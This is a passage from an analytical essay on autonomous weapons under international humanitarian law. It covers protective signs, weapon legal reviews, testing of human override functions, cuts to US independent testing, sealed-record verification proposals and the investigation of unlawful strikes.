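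The strongest reply from those who want weapons to respect signs is that people could still attack a target that an autonomous weapon had spared. Suppose 50 vehicles with red crosses use a road in a week, and two of them carry shells. An autonomous weapon that ignored the sign would endanger 48 ambulances, while one that respected it would let two loads of shells through. But people could still follow a suspicious vehicle, watch it unload at a gun position and attack it with another weapon once they had lawful grounds.

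The reply is less convincing if misuse becomes common. With 40 false ambulances for every ten real ones, a commander would be under heavy pressure to disable the check. If that happened, the law would still protect the real ambulances, but the weapon would no longer help to enforce it. Prosecuting people who misuse the emblem would help to limit misuse, though prosecution normally comes long after the attack.

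Digital emblems could make forgery harder because a ministry or the ICRC could sign them, just as a commander's equipment can authenticate a stop command. A signature would show who had vouched for a hospital, but not whether someone had since moved a mortar into the courtyard. No-strike lists have a similar weakness. An enemy who learns which buildings are listed can move soldiers into them, and the attacker then needs good intelligence to justify removing a building from the list.

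### Does an unmarked person become fair game?

A weapon that attacks unless it finds a protective sign or a list entry reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The danger is greatest for civilians who carry no sign and appear on no list, and they make up nearly the whole population of a town.

Scholz and Galliott's design largely avoids this objection if it is used as intended. Their software can cancel an attack but not authorise one, so someone must already have good grounds for thinking that the target is lawful. This works for a cruise missile aimed at a particular bunker, but much less well for a loitering munition that searches for its own targets. If the software fails to recognise something as protected, a loose target profile may be the only remaining check before the munition attacks.

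The problem affects Arkin's governor more directly because the governor also grants permission to attack. Arkin could answer that the governor requires a positive reason to attack as well as the absence of a prohibition. That is the right rule, but protection then depends on how well the machine can establish that someone is a fighter, and lists and signs were meant to avoid that difficulty.

Human users can make the same error even if the software is designed correctly. If the accounts of Minab are accurate, some staff took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the data were sound, although Palantir says that checking the data was not its job. A pilot who knows that a missile will not strike a hospital may likewise look less carefully for one. An army could guard against this by forbidding its planners to treat a clear result from a list or a protective check as evidence that a target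 is lawful. Planners would have to record separate grounds for each attack, including when someone last confirmed the building's use.

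## How could anyone check that the limits are built in and kept?

A government that promises to give its weapons a stop command and to leave people out of their target profiles first has to check that its own engineers and suppliers have done both. It owns the weapons, so it can test them, read the software and question the operators. Other governments have the most reason to doubt the promise, but they need permission to make any of these checks.

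### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Government lawyers usually do this by studying the weapon's design, test results and intended uses. They can approve a weapon on conditions, such as use only at sea. Mexico's delegate told the GGE's final session that reviews are necessary to identify such conditions in advance, according to a United Nations transcript.

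A reviewer has to apply existing law, and no treaty yet requires an override or forbids autonomous attacks on soldiers. A reviewer could therefore approve a munition that seeks out and attacks infantry and that nobody can recall, as long as its users could still obey the general rules in some places. New limits would change that result only in states that had accepted them as binding.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. The United States has reviewed its new weapons since the 1970s under its own policy. Article 36 does not require anyone to publish a review, so outsiders often cannot tell whether one took place.

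Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the protocol defines neither "new" nor "weapons, means and methods of warfare". The missing definitions matter more for software than for artillery shells, because a supplier may change a target-recognition model every month and lawyers may disagree about which version counts as a new weapon.

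The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS asked states to review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In a statement to the group, *Box IV* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots campaign asked for the word "significant" to be removed because states could interpret it too permissively. The concern is reasonable, since engineers may not know how much an update matters until they test it. Without the word, however, lawyers would have to review every update that affected targeting at all.

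Directive 3000.09 has a more practical answer to the same problem. It requires testers to repeat software tests after a change, confirm that critical safety features still work, and test any new behaviour the change introduces. Computers can run many of these tests automatically, and the lawyers can review the weapon again if the results differ.

The directive's senior review goes further than Article 36 because it covers the law and also American policy on human judgement and on limits of time and area. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at each of the review's two stages. A law of December 2024 requires the department to report to Congress each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

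### What a test would have to show

A convincing test of an override would cover every step from the operator's screen to the weapon's change of course. Testers would have civilians appear at moments the operator did not expect, and measure how often the weapon turned away in time. They would repeat this at long range, under jamming, with several weapons in the air and with the main computer frozen. A demonstration in which an engineer presses a button and a drone lands shows only that the override function exists.

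Testers need many trials to show that a weapon does not attack excluded targets. As with the missile-range standard, they need about 3,000 trials, in this case encounters with ambulances, without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the weapon would attack fewer than one in 1,000 under the same conditions. To show this separately for daylight, darkness, rain, snow and smoke, they need 15,000. Even then, an army whose weapons encountered 5,000 ambulances during a war could expect up to five attacks on them.

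Testing a live weapon against 15,000 real ambulances is impractical, so most of these trials have to take place in simulation. The December text called for "realistic simulations", and the draft of July 2026, as the ICRC describes it, for testing in "realistic and variable" environments. Simulations can reveal many faults in a complex weapon, so Stop Killer Robots went too far in warning that they can indicate how simpler weapons will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones. But a simulation includes only the situations its programmers thought of, so a test that finds no faults is weak evidence that none remain.

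A test also applies only to the target profile the weapon carried at the time. To enforce a ban on targeting people, reviewers would therefore have to check who can change the profile and whether the weapon records the change.

Learning systems are harder to check. Engineers can often predict how an aircraft part will behave between two tested loads, but a model that recognises an ambulance in sunshine and in rain may still fail to recognise one when the sun comes out on a wet road. Goussac and Boulanin write that formal proofs of reliability are hard to apply to machine learning, and that tests give only a partial picture. Engineers may also be unable to work out why a model made a mistake, in which case they cannot be sure they have corrected it.

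Suppose a model passes 3,000 ambulance trials in March, and the supplier retrains it in April on pictures of snow. The new version may do better in winter but worse on ambulances, and the March result is little help in predicting whether it will. If full testing takes six weeks and the supplier sends an update every four, troops will never have a fully tested version. But slower updates could let the enemy catch up. In Ukraine, according to Goussac and Boulanin, an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts.

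If a stop function runs on separate equipment, testers can keep most of their earlier results for it when only the recognition software changes. They can't do this for limits on excluded targets if those limits depend on the same software that the supplier keeps changing.

### Who does the testing

A manufacturer knows its weapon best but also has the strongest motive to report good results. Goussac and Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute therefore argue that states need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, or access to independent testers they trust. They also want states to tell suppliers in advance which error rates, confidence levels and test methods they will accept. A contract could then require, for instance, that 99 of 100 stop commands take effect within two seconds, and the army could refuse delivery of a weapon that failed.

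Such testing needs money and engineers that many countries lack. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin saw this as a strong reason for states to share methods. They could share a way of testing an override without revealing how any particular weapon finds its targets.

Governments in a hurry to buy weapons are tempted to test them less. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online government marketplace with more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details about how it works. Britain now aims to deliver digital equipment within three years. In November 2025 its defence ministry began a pilot, the AI Model Arena, that measures competing models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability and security.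 The pilot might let Britain buy faster without relying on sellers' claims.

The United States had one of the strongest independent checks, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in the field or in tests. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, explains that operational testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. This matters for human override because a stop command that meets its specification in a laboratory can still arrive too late in a battle.

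Hegseth's order of May 2025 limited the Pentagon's independent test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that the cuts were expected to save $300 million a year.

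| | Before the cuts | After the order | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Of these, cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

These figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber team, whose work is the most relevant to forged stop commands, benefited more from the partial recovery than the land team, which remained at about a quarter of its former size. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though GAO says several factors contributed to the drop.

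The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some of them outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They lost access to central test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. The loss of data and expertise has already happened, but the warning about shortcomings is a forecast by people whose own office had lost posts. GAO's published findings do not address autonomous weapons specifically.

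Some staff also feared that the armed services would avoid certain tests by using a purchasing route meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. By February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). A cheap autonomous drone that a service wants quickly would suit this route.

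Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the office has also removed all its public reports from its website. Foreign governments and researchers could previously read those reports to learn about faults in major American weapons. They now have to take more of the department's assurances on trust.

### Why states cannot easily inspect each other's weapons

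Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to inspect than the number of missile silos or the size of a gun, because the same drone can attack with or without human approval depending on its software. A Patriot crew can likewise change modes with a setting. An inspector who watches a drone obey a stop command may have no way of knowing what software it will carry the next day.

Reading a weapon's code would not prove that the limits are built in, even if a state allowed it. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes that even well-documented software can be very hard to interpret and that a state could deliberately obscure it. The hardware provides only limited evidence. An armed vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator presumably works autonomously, but a vehicle with a radio link may be able to work without it. States also have good reason to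 keep target profiles secret, because an enemy who knew which outline a weapon was programmed to detect could disguise its vehicles.

### Sealed records of human decisions

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists in a group of scholars that campaigns for robot arms control, proposed a way round the problem. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accepted that nobody could prove the absence of an autonomous mode. They suggested checking, after a suspicious attack, whether a person had made the decision. Their scheme has five steps:

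1. The operator's console saves the pictures and data the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device beside the console stores the time and a "hash", a short code calculated from the part of the record around the decision. The authors call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
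3. The console sends the hash to a second box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. The state keeps the full record, and inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes.
5. If evidence suggests an illegal attack, the organisation asks for the record, recalculates the hash and compares the two.

Changing even one digit of the record changes its hash. Suppose a missile hits a bus at 10:25 and the government later produces a video of an officer approving the attack at 10:24. If staff made the video the next day, its hash will not match the one the box stored at 10:24. The government's account is also false if the box on the weapon shows that the weapon fired before anyone gave a command.

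Gubrud and Altmann argue that the records would not expose military secrets, because inspectors would hold only hashes, which reveal nothing about the records behind them. A state would open a record only for an inquiry into a particular attack. This protects routine operations well, but the inquiry would concern the attack that the state least wanted to discuss, and the state could refuse to open the record. The scheme also depends on governments giving inspectors access to their consoles, and in September 2026 governments would not even keep a clause on traceability in a non-binding report.

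Forgery is a harder problem. A hash can show that nobody has changed a record since the box stored it, but not that the record was genuine when stored. A government could let software choose every target and pay a clerk to press the button. The saved pictures and video would help to expose this, particularly if the clerk approved forty targets in a minute. Gubrud and Altmann claim only that the evidence they propose would be difficult to forge. A record also would not show whether an attentive operator had understood the picture.

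A government could also keep some weapons without boxes. The two physicists argue that militarily useful autonomous weapons would need large-scale development and testing, which other states' intelligence services would probably notice. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2013, because Ukrainian companies sell terminal guidance as an add-on for ordinary drones and developers can do much of their testing on computers.

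Many weapons would also destroy their own records. A loitering munition, for example, blows up its recording box when it attacks. The box at the console would survive, so investigators could still tell whether a person had approved the attack, but not what the munition did afterwards. Ukraine makes drones by the million, and no organisation could register each one and inspect its box. Consoles are fewer and last longer, so a scheme that covered only consoles would be more realistic.

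Gubrud and Altmann designed their proposal for a treaty under which a person must approve nearly every attack. If a treaty let weapons choose their own targets under supervision, there would often be no approval to record. The console could still seal the target profile, the limits on time and area, the software version and the state of the link. After a massacre, a government that had sent out a munition with a target profile for people could not claim that the profile had described tanks.

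Gubrud expected the scheme to deter violations. It probably would deter a state that cared about its reputation and feared an inquiry. A state fighting for survival might refuse to cooperate and accept the resulting suspicion.

### Treaties with inspectors and treaties with reports

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its capability. The organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined. They could do so partly because laboratories can identify the traces that chemical weapons leave in soil and in victims' bodies. The crater from a drone strike does not show whether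 the drone chose its own target or a pilot steered it.

The mine ban treaty relies mainly on annual reports in which governments state how many mines they hold and have destroyed. Members can ask for a fact-finding mission, but in practice campaigners do much of the checking through the yearly Landmine Monitor, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as the treaty's de facto verification. This works reasonably well because villagers, doctors and clearance teams find the mines. They would have much more trouble finding out whether a drone's stop command had worked.

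A treaty can also succeed without checks. States generally respect the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which has no compliance measures of its own. But the protocol banned a weapon that armies did not yet depend on.

A sixth CCW protocol would probably rely on reports, because the convention has no inspectors and any party could block adding them. Governments could report which autonomous weapons had passed legal review, how often their stop functions had failed in tests, and how many incidents they had investigated. A government could lie, but its allies, journalists and former soldiers would then have a specific statement to compare with the facts.

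### Who would investigate an unlawful attack?

The last paragraph of the December 2025 text leaves investigation to the states themselves, which "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and for acting on them. This is one of the text's few uses of "must". Internal investigation is practical because the attacker holds most of the records, but the attacker also has the most to lose. Months after the Minab school strike, the Pentagon had published no findings, which shows how slowly a military may report on itself.

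According to the UN transcript, In den Bosch told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the final report contains measures on responsibility and accountability, but did not describe an outside investigator. Several such investigators already exist. UN commissions can interview witnesses and study wreckage, though a government can refuse them entry. The International Criminal Court can prosecute individuals, but the United States, Russia and Israel are not members, which limits its reach. Additional Protocol I provides for a permanent fact-finding commission, which states set up in 1991 and which received its first case in 2017.

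| Evidence | What it can show | Why investigators may not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments and crater | The type of weapon and sometimes its maker | Fire, looting or an enemy who controls the site |
| Satellite pictures and bystanders' videos | Who and what was there | Cloud, darkness or no witnesses |
| Orders and target profile | What the commander meant to attack | The state keeps them secret |
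| Console and link records | Whether anyone could have stopped the weapon, and tried to | The state deletes or withholds them |
| The weapon's own pictures | What the software classified as a target | The explosion destroys them unless the weapon has sent them |

Outsiders can usually collect the evidence in the first two rows, but that evidence seldom shows whether a person approved the attack. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Libyan government forces had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating troops a year earlier. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It published no evidence of which mode the drones had used or whether they had killed anyone, though headlines announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer replied that an operator has to approve the Kargu's attacks.

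The state's own investigators would also lack some evidence. In the earlier example of the industrial estate, jamming cut the munition's link at 10:12 and it attacked a lorry beside fleeing families at 10:25. Investigators could recover the launch order, the target profile, the morning's surveillance pictures and the time the link failed. From these they could judge whether the commander should have launched the munition. The pictures from the last thirteen minutes existed only on board, so nobody could establish whether the munition had attacked a military lorry or mistaken a civilian lorry for one.
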